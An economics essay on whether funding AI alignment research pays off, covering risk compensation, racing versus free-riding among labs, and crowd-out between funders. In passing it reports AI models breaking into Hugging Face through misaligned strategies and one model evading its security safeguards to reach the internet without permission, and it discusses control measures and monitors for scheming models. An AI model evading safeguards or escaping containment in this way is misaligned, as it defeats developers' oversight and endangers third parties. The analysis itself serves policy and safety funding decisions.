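Even research that adds nothing to capability could fail to reduce risk if people respond by being less careful, which economists call risk compensation. The classic study, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), found signs that American drivers took more risks after the safety regulations of the 1960s. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other researchers' findings that seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

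Later evidence pointed to a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation by drivers, but the equipment's benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. The question stayed open, partly because most studies relied on aggregate statistics, as noted in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). Such statistics cannot show whether the people with safer cars were the ones driving faster.

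Racing drivers seem to offset more of the benefit of safety improvements than commuters do, by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Frontier labs are more like racing drivers than commuters in that they gain a great deal from being slightly faster than their rivals.

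### When a lab gives back the whole gain

The economist Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* uses a simple model to work out when the offset is partial, full or worse. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then decides how capable a system to deploy, C. If the system causes a catastrophe, the lab gets 0. Otherwise it gets C + k, where k measures how much better than extinction the lab considers life without AI. In the basic version, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so the lab maximises

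e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k, where C is capability and S is safety work. When k is zero, the lab matches any increase in safety work with an equal increase in capability, so the chance of survival stays at about 37%. When k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, extra safety work can lower the chance of survival by leading the lab to deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

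This result assumes that the lab always wants more capability. Airlines, by contrast, would gain little from flying recklessly. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. The next table shows the model with a similar limit, where k is 1 and the lab gains nothing from raising C above 3 (both figures are invented).

| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival |
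|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Safety work backfires until the lab reaches its limit. After that, additional safety work has its full effect. The lab's expected benefit rises in every row, but bystanders who value life without AI ten times as much as the lab does would be worse off than at the start until safety work passed about 11.

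Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI, though he suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. In this model, the size of the effect depends on what limits a lab's speed. A lab that already goes as fast as its money and chips allow cannot speed up in response to better safeguards, so the most reckless labs may compensate least. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in shows that caution is sometimes what limits a lab. Better safeguards might have shortened that pause, and OpenAI would then have used part of the safety gain to go faster.

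### Suppressed warning signs

Governments and the public also adjust to safety work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a forum post, argues that we should judge safety work only after everyone has responded to it. It compares safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming incidents prompt companies and governments to do more, and their effort falls again as incidents become rarer. A donor who pays to prevent small incidents may therefore replace work that those incidents would have prompted.

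The post argues that such a donor could even do slight harm. If safety will be inadequate by the time AI systems are able to take over, the best hope might be a serious but contained incident that frightens governments into a treaty. Research that prevents the incident would remove the warning. The post therefore suggests holding back control measures, which restrain models that may be working against their developers, until models could take over without them. It favours funding policy advocacy, ways to verify a treaty, and ambitious alignment research that would not affect today's models.

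The Hugging Face incident supports the half of the thermostat argument that says effort rises after an incident, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks. Nobody has yet observed the other half, in which effort falls after a quiet period. Waiting until the last safe moment to switch on safeguards is also dangerous, because a lab could easily miss that moment. Even METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models.

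Research can also make a warning clearer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Without people able to make that diagnosis, governments might have learned only that they needed better computer security.

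### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

An argument that appeared on an effective altruist forum in 2026 concludes that strong research combined with weak regulation could put a reckless lab in the lead. It has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable models improve them faster.
2. Careful labs develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
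4. Without regulation, careful labs will adopt more of the new safety methods.

A leading lab could plausibly keep its lead, because it attracts investment and can use its own models for research. But spillovers between firms with similar technology are a reason to expect leads to shrink.

The second is the weakest, as the argument's author suspects. Safeguards do take time and computing power. But one of the argument's main examples is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. That designation arose from a dispute with the Defense Department, not from an alignment grant. *PropensityBench* also found almost no correlation between how safe models are and how capable they are, although it cannot show how much faster a careful lab would have moved without its safeguards.

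The third premise is nearly true by definition, because "reckless" here means releasing models sooner and with fewer checks. Such a lab is most dangerous if it is also at the frontier, and whether it is depends on the first two premises.

The evidence is best for the fourth. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. All these companies had access to published research. RLHF, by contrast, spread across the industry because it helped sell products, so companies probably differ most in adopting safeguards that cost more than they earn.

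Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not account for research that makes safeguards cheaper. If OpenAI's monitoring raised its computing costs by 2% instead of 20%, using it would put a careful lab at less of a disadvantage and give a careless lab less reason to refuse.

### How much of the gain survives

Risk compensation defeats the case for funding only if it offsets the whole gain in safety. Suppose research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% if labs did not respond. If their response cancels half of that gain, the risk still falls to 9%. The research then costs twice as much per unit of safety, so a billion dollars would have to directly reduce the risk by 0.6 in a million, rather than 0.3, to pay for itself counting only American lives. The road studies mostly point to a partial offset, as does a calibrated estimate for racing labs, which the next section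 discusses.

The side effects also vary by project. Work on making models more helpful is likely to improve a product, while a test that detects when a model is lying may delay the model's release. A funder worried about speeding up AI can move money from the first kind of work to the second without cutting its total funding.

Governments also need research before they can write useful rules. *AIR-BENCH Live* draws its tests from 31 clauses in laws, official guidance and voluntary commitments, including 17 from the United States and six from China. Rules based on bad tests would also be bad. Wang and colleagues found that on one benchmark, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour by AI agents, a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 real models. A regulator that adopted that score as its standard could reward a useless monitor. Even a rule that labs spend a fixed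 share of their budgets on safety would need a way to exclude capability work relabelled as safety.

### What to fund, and what to watch for

If the main worry is that safety research also makes models more capable, funders should favour problems that persist or worsen as models grow, such as dishonesty under pressure. They should also ask applicants to report how closely their measurements of safety track capability. The best check is to train the same model with and without a new method. The results would support the critics if capability improved a lot and safety only a little, and count against them if safety clearly improved with little change in capability.

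Risk compensation strengthens the case for funding research that reveals faults or prepares for future systems, and weakens it for research that mainly reassures a lab about its next release. If labs shortened testing or gave AI agents broader permissions after adopting a safeguard, that would suggest they were offsetting some of the safety gain. The thermostat argument would gain support if OpenAI cut its monitoring after a year without incidents while its models kept improving, and would look weaker if OpenAI kept the monitoring in place.

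Uneven adoption is a reason to fund cheaper safeguards, along with the tests and policy work that would let governments require them. If the argument is right, careful labs will fall behind after adopting costly methods, and the gap in safety scores between companies will widen. The argument would be much weaker if careless labs adopted published methods within a few months without a legal requirement.

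## Do AI companies free-ride on one another's safety work?

When a lab publishes a way to catch a model lying, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research, which gives them a reason to spend less on such work. Even if nobody published anything, labs would have a reason to neglect safety, because time and chips spent on it slow a lab down, the fastest lab may win most of the market, and a catastrophe would hurt every lab whichever one caused it. People often call both behaviours free-riding, but it is clearer to use that word only when labs spend less because they can use rivals' findings, and to call it racing when they give up safety for speed.

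Donors and governments can make up for free-riding by paying for the research that labs leave undone. They can do much less about racing with money alone, because a lab in a hurry may not stop to use that research.

### How labs respond when a rival spends more

In the five-party example, each party wants the total to reach 1 and doesn't care who pays. If a rival adds 10 cents, a party's best response is to give 10 cents less. A private return weakens this effect. In the version where the private benefit is as large as the shared one, each party gives 7.2. If one rival adds 10 and the others give the same as before, a party's best response is to reduce its contribution only to about 6.9, a cut of about 3 cents for each extra dollar. Labs whose alignment research mostly improves their own products should therefore free-ride very little.

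A racing lab cares about its rival's speed, and about its rival's safety budget only if that budget affects the rival's speed or the danger. A rival that moves chips from capability research to safety will finish later. The other labs could then be more careful without falling behind, or they could see a chance to pull ahead.

| What a rival does | If labs mainly free-ride | If labs mainly race |
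|---|---|---|
| Publishes more safety findings | They do less of the same research | They may develop faster, because speed has become less dangerous |
| Slows down to work on safety | They carry on, and copy whatever it publishes | They slow down or speed up, depending on the prize |
| Publishes its capability findings | Their safety spending does not change | They slow down, because a lead is harder to win |

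### A race with nothing to copy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early model of a race to develop AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, teams learn nothing from one another's safety work, so they can't free-ride on findings, but they still take too little care.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

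Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader keeps its place only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, so it chooses

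s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is greater than e. A leader can afford exactly as much safety as its lead allows, and the lead tends to shrink as more teams join.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster. All then choose a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Setting both μ and e to 1 gives the following chances of disaster.

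| Number of teams | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. So does letting teams know how close they are to one another, because those in a close race cut safety to stay ahead. Enmity between teams matters even more. If enmity (e) is 0.5, two uninformed teams choose full safety, and the risk for two informed teams falls to 42%.

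Frontier labs resemble the informed teams. They can test each other's products on the day of release, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the model has a single race with a single winner, and its result about knowledge may not hold when labs try to keep an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh on two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold. In that work, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm cannot tell whether its rival is keeping its word.

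### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. Safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole devotes more of the pool to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

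The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff to the firm that reaches AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody builds it, which is worth 0, but if someone is going to, each firm would rather build it itself.

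This explains how a company's leaders can sincerely warn of catastrophe while spending billions to develop AI faster. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may want common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that it lowers the chance of doom when the number of firms is below a critical threshold and raises it when the number is above. With few competitors, richer firms can invest more in safety as well as speed, so making compute scarcer or more expensive could backfire. Public commitments also help in the model, because if one company can convincingly promise to move more carefully, its competitors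 should slow down as well, whereas free-riders would speed up.

### Three labs in 18 months or 69

Gan models the race numerically and separates two forces behind it. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab during the race destroys the value of all the labs. If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. A one-month lead improves a lab's odds of winning that prize.

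Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before models become dangerous. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. An industry under a common rule accepts the extra month if V is at least r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future income. A racing lab accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain.

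Gan sets r at 0.25%. With three labs, the first term on the right is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. This is the same public-goods problem, with caution as the public good. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5%, bringing the total to 8.25%. A racing lab therefore wants about 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would want if they decided together.

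| Who decides, and what they count | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count a third of the danger, and speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

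The prize alone, or disregard for most of the danger alone, leaves the labs spending very little on capability research. Together they produce a fast race, because a lab that ignores most of the danger has little reason not to pursue the prize.

The 18-month figure in the top row is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 75% risk and the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had chosen all three by judgment. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore estimates how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule if the scenario were right, not how fast real labs are moving.

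The explanation for the race also changes with the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the sharing of danger would be enough in Gan's model to make labs spend more than half their compute on capability, so a prize is no longer needed to explain why they spend half. Several median estimates from surveys of AI researchers, 5% to 10%, fall in this range, although the questions were not about development at full speed. Someone who accepts those estimates should attribute less of the race to the contest for the market and more to each lab's neglect of the danger to others.

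The same model estimates risk compensation. Suppose each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge. If the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, up to a doubling, the labs' response offset between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Counting only American lives, an offset of 30% raises the cut in risk needed to justify a billion dollars of research from 0.3 in a million to about 0.43, measured before the labs respond.

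In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the whole danger that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Free-riding on capability research would be useful, because no lab would hurry to make discoveries that its rivals received the same day. In practice, publication takes time, and labs would hold back some research. The findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

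### Findings that labs publish and withhold

A lab can free-ride only on safety research that other labs share, and labs do publish a good deal. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 safety papers from three labs in less than three years, and OpenAI has publicly described how its models came to break into Hugging Face. But labs also withhold information, as Anthropic did when it left out of its public risk report examples that made METR's reviewers think worse of its monitoring. Outsiders don't know how many safety findings the companies keep private, so they can't say what share is published.

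AI companies share some findings only with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information among themselves, but have revealed very little about how the arrangement works. Findings shared this way are a club good. A member lab can save money by using them, while a university group without access may spend a grant rediscovering them.

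We can infer little about how selfish a lab is from its decision to publish safety research. A method for detecting deception probably wins few customers, and if rivals adopt it, their models are less likely to cause a disaster that also hurts the lab that published it. Even a company that cared only about its own survival would therefore have reason to release such a method, though it would have more reason to withhold one that also improved its product. We should expect labs to be most open about the research with the least commercial value, which is also the research that rivals are most tempted to leave to others.

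Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy depends on rivals copying its safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the company encourages this. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

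If that is right, a rival's safety work leads labs to do more, since good practice helps them hire, whereas free-riding would lead them to do less. But the account comes from the company whose strategy it supports, and it gives no examples that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. He also objects that a lab which leads in order to set a good example draws others into a faster race, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Visible practices are also the easiest to copy. A recruit can mention a published safety policy but is less likely to know how much compute a company gives its alignment team.

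### The AI Safety Fund

The labs have tried to pay for research jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, supported the AI Safety Fund when it opened in late 2023. So did Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The eight donors together provided a little over $10 million.

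Another nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The 11 projects that shared the $5 million came from more than 100 proposals. The projects included Apollo Research's monitor for scheming AI agents and several studies of biological and cyber risks, which are not alignment research. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

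The Forum has not broken the total down by donor. Even if the four companies had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have given about $2.5 million, a third of what OpenAI alone later gave to the Alignment Project. Racing cannot explain such a small sum, because companies of this size could have given ten times as much without delaying a model by a day. Free-riding explains it better, since each company could leave the funding to the others and to philanthropists.

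But there are possible explanations other than free-riding. A company may think that its own staff, who have access to its newest models, will do more with the money than outside grantees. It may also have joined the fund mainly to show goodwill, and $2.5 million may have been enough for that. The fund is good evidence that labs give little to shared outside research, but not that they spend less on their own research because of what others publish.

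### Competition law

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and safety agreements can resemble the ones it forbids. Felstead lists the main worries as restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market, and sharing commercially sensitive information. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. From 2000 until 2024, joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission recognised that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers.

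The legal risk probably varies with the kind of cooperation. Labs could test each other's models, report accidents to one another, pool computing power for safety experiments, or jointly build a model to study. Sharing the cost of research in these ways would reduce free-riding. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold would address racing, but it looks more like competitors agreeing to hold back output.

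Joint research has some legal footing. Gan, citing Justice Department guidance, notes that US officials generally weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition. Labs have also cooperated in several ways despite the legal uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Forum has the AI Safety Fund and an information-sharing agreement. Antitrust law therefore seems to explain the lack of a binding agreement to slow down better than it explains the fund's small size.

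Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, even if the labs would win. This is plausible because a company's lawyers have little to gain from approving a joint project and much to lose if they are wrong. But the law is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to do something costly. If regulators clearly permitted joint research and it still stayed small, something other than legal risk would have to be the cause.

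A legal slowdown would not be secure either. Even if all labs slowed down equally and none lost its place, each would still gain by secretly speeding up, so someone would have to check how the labs were using their chips.

### From the September accord to Anthropic's delay

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Racing gives a lab a reason to want its rivals to slow down, while free-riding does not, unless those rivals would publish more as a result. Every lab in the models prefers a slower race, provided the others slow down too.

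The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contained no slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the commitments as voluntary.

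Audits could still reduce free-riding, because a company can less easily rely entirely on the others' safety work when an outsider checks that every company has a working safety team. But the accord sets no penalties and no limits on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Even if the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs would raise capability research to 75% by taking compute from their customers, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety research would reduce the risk to 4%.

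Two months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay, which announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, which may matter more to the supply of alignment research than the delay.

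By Gan's numbers, a six-week delay is a moderate sacrifice. It would lower a lab's chance of beating two equal rivals to the prize from 33% to about 31%. With the risk at 75%, a selfish lab would accept that loss if the delay cut the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. So an outsider cannot infer from the delay alone that Anthropic was acting against its own interests.

The models give different predictions of how rivals respond to the delay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down after a lab credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a rival whose odds improve has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. But the rivals are also in a closer contest with each other, so a month's lead is worth more, which is a reason to hurry. Under Gan's main assumptions these effects cancel out, so a small delay by one lab does not change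 what the others do, but a large one does. If one lab almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, calling on labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier, so the idea was not a reaction to Anthropic's delay (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

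OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Two delays within three months could mean that caution at one lab encourages caution at another, or equally that both companies had the same worries about similar models. Anthropic announced its delay only a few days ago, so it is too soon to know whether its rivals will use the six weeks to catch up.

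On balance, the labs' conduct fits racing better than free-riding. The labs say they cannot slow down alone, and they ask for limits that would bind everyone. The AI Safety Fund is the main sign of free-riding, and it involved very little money. But the labs' statements are weak evidence because they don't commit the labs to anything, and a company that is ahead may also favour limits because they would protect its lead.

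### Data that could separate free-riding from racing

The most useful data would be each lab's monthly spending on alignment by topic, including staff and computing power. Researchers could then see whether labs change their spending or release dates after a rival publishes a major result. If labs free-ride, we should expect them to cut their own work on that topic and keep their release dates. If they race, they might release models sooner and leave their spending on the topic unchanged.

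However, a lab may spend less on a problem because a rival has already solved it, which avoids waste and lets its researchers move to another problem. Free-riding would show up as a fall in the lab's whole alignment budget, or as several labs waiting for each other to start on a problem they all want solved.

Release dates would give a separate test. Labs that race should spend less time on safety testing when a competitor is close behind or has just launched a better model, whereas free-riding gives them no reason to do so. Researchers could get much of this evidence from public release dates and test scores, but they would need the companies' records to learn when testing began and which checks were skipped.

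Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the effects of shared ideas from those of competition for customers, and their method could help distinguish free-riding from racing. A lab can free-ride on any group whose models resemble its own, even a university or a company that sells to different customers, but it races only against those who might take its market. Free-riding is the likelier explanation if alignment budgets respond mainly to research by technically similar groups, and racing is likelier if they respond mainly to the progress of commercial rivals. Bloom and colleagues compared hundreds of firms. There are too few frontier labs to do the same, so researchers would have to compare many topics and model releases within each lab.

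Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access similar to employees'. If evaluators at several labs recorded the same figures, such as the share of compute spent on alignment and the days of testing before each release, they could publish the overall pattern without disclosing any company's budget or other secrets.

Anthropic's delay is an early chance to try this. Evaluators could record whether rivals bring forward their next training runs before January, and whether they cut their alignment work after Anthropic publishes what it learned during the six weeks.

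## Does one funder's money displace another's?

Other funders, like labs, can spend less on alignment research when someone else has paid for it. If a foundation gives a university $10 million for alignment research, a ministry that had planned to fund the same group may give $6 million less, so the field gains only $4 million. Economists call this crowd-out, and they call it crowd-in when one funder's money leads another to give more. The ministry can spend its $6 million on something else, so the money isn't wasted, but $6 million of the foundation's grant has in effect paid for that other spending instead of alignment.

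### Outside money in the five-party example

In the original example, each party keeps giving until another dollar is worth only a dollar to it, which happens when the total reaches 1. Now suppose an outsider, such as a foreign government, adds an amount T. The total becomes G = T + 5g, and a party gains by giving more only while 1/√(T + 5g) is greater than 1. The five parties therefore stop giving when T + 5g = 1, so together they give 1 − T. Each dollar from the outsider displaces a dollar of their gifts until they give nothing.

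| Outside money | Gifts from the five parties | Total spending | Net gain of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

The outsider's first $1 million adds no research, because the five parties cut their own gifts by the same amount. After that they have no gifts left to cut, so each further dollar adds a dollar of research funding. Crowd-out therefore raises the outsider's cost of reaching the optimum only from $24 million to $25 million.

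Crowd-out can't exceed what the others would have given, so it offsets the largest share of a grant when the grant is small and somebody else already gives a lot. If one of the five is an enthusiast who pays 9 alone, an outsider has to spend 9 before the total rises. Small donors face the same problem in a field with one dominant funder. If that funder wants a fixed amount of research and will pay for whatever is missing, their gifts only reduce what it spends.

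Large funders worry about this. The charity evaluator GiveWell advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2014 and 2015, GiveWell was concerned that if the foundation fully funded its recommended charities, smaller donors would stop giving to them, so it advised the foundation to leave part of the funding gap for others.

### The neutrality theorem

Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply of a public good unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved a more general version in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), which holds as long as nobody loses more income than they were giving. Economists call the result the neutrality theorem. It also applies to a government that taxes contributors and spends the money on the same good.

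To see why, suppose the government taxes each party an amount t and spends the money on research, and a party then makes a gift g. The party's total payment is z = t + g. It keeps w − z for itself, and total research is z plus everything the others pay in taxes and gifts. Before the tax, the party faced the same choice with z as its gift, so it chooses the same z and cuts its gift by t. In the five-party example, a tax of 0.1 on each party raises 0.5 for research, each party lowers its gift from 0.2 to 0.1, and the total stays at 1.

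The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The tax must fall on people who were already giving, and it must not exceed their gifts. A tax of 1 on each party would raise total spending to 5, because a party can't reduce its gift below zero. Contributors must also know about the government's spending, regard it as a perfect substitute for their own, and care only about the total.

Most taxpayers give nothing to alignment research, so a government grant mainly reaches the field as outside money. The five-party example slightly understates how much such a grant adds, because it assumes that a party's wealth has no effect on how much research it wants. People usually want more of a good when they are richer, and outside money leaves contributors richer because they can give less. But the difference is small. If each of five contributors would put 10 cents of any extra dollar of wealth into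 research, an outside dollar would raise the total by only about 2 cents.

### Warm glow

Donors do not treat their own gifts and government spending as interchangeable. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), James Andreoni explained this by supposing that people also get satisfaction, or "warm glow," from the act of giving. Someone else's donation can't supply that satisfaction, so a donor has a reason to keep giving after the government starts funding the same cause.

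Warm glow works like the private return in the earlier example, where a party ends up with w − g + 2√G + 2r√(5g). The last term can stand for satisfaction instead of sales. If P is the sum of the five gifts, the parties stop giving when

1/√(T + P) + 5r/√P = 1.

Differentiating this at T = 0 shows that the first dollar of outside money reduces gifts by 1/(1 + 5r).

| Private benefit relative to shared benefit (r) | Gifts displaced by the first outside dollar |
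|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 |
| 0.2 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $0.17 |
| 3 | $0.06 |

The formula suggests that different payers will react very differently to public money. Labs that study alignment largely to improve their own products would hardly cut back when a government pays for research, just as they would hardly free-ride on one another. A foundation that cares only about the total, not who gets the credit, would cut its own funding by almost as much as the government adds. But it would then look for the next best use of its money, which may also be alignment research.

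### Government grants and private donations

Economists have mostly tested these predictions on ordinary charities. Kingma (1989) studied listeners' gifts to 63 American public radio stations, a good test because listeners and governments pay for the same broadcasts. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by about 13.5 cents. Manzoor and Straub (2005) repeated the analysis with newer data and could not confirm the result, so even this small effect is doubtful.

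Andreoni and Payne (2003) asked whether donors or charities were responding to the grants. They followed several hundred American arts and social service organisations through their tax returns and found that charities cut their fundraising significantly after receiving a government grant. In a larger 2011 study of more than 8,000 charities, they estimated crowd-out at about 75% and attributed nearly all of it to reduced fundraising. A $10,000 grant led a typical charity to spend $1,370 less on fundraising, and its donations fell by $7,271. Including the savings on fundraising, the charity was about $4,100 better off.

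A funder's options for reducing crowd-out depend on why other donors give less. If they believe the problem is solved, the funder can do little except keep quiet about its grant. If the recipient has stopped asking them for money, the funder can require it to keep fundraising.

De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined the published estimates in a meta-analysis. About two thirds of the estimates showed crowd-out and a third showed crowd-in. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in studies of real donations it was associated with an increase of 6 cents.

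Neither figure is obviously the right one. People in experiments see the government's contribution and know that it goes to the same cause, whereas few radio listeners know what their station receives from the state. But studies of real donations have trouble isolating the effect of government funding, because a famine increases both public and private giving, and a well-run charity attracts both kinds of funder. Such influences can hide crowd-out, which may be why Andreoni and Payne found so much of it when they used statistical methods meant to remove those influences.

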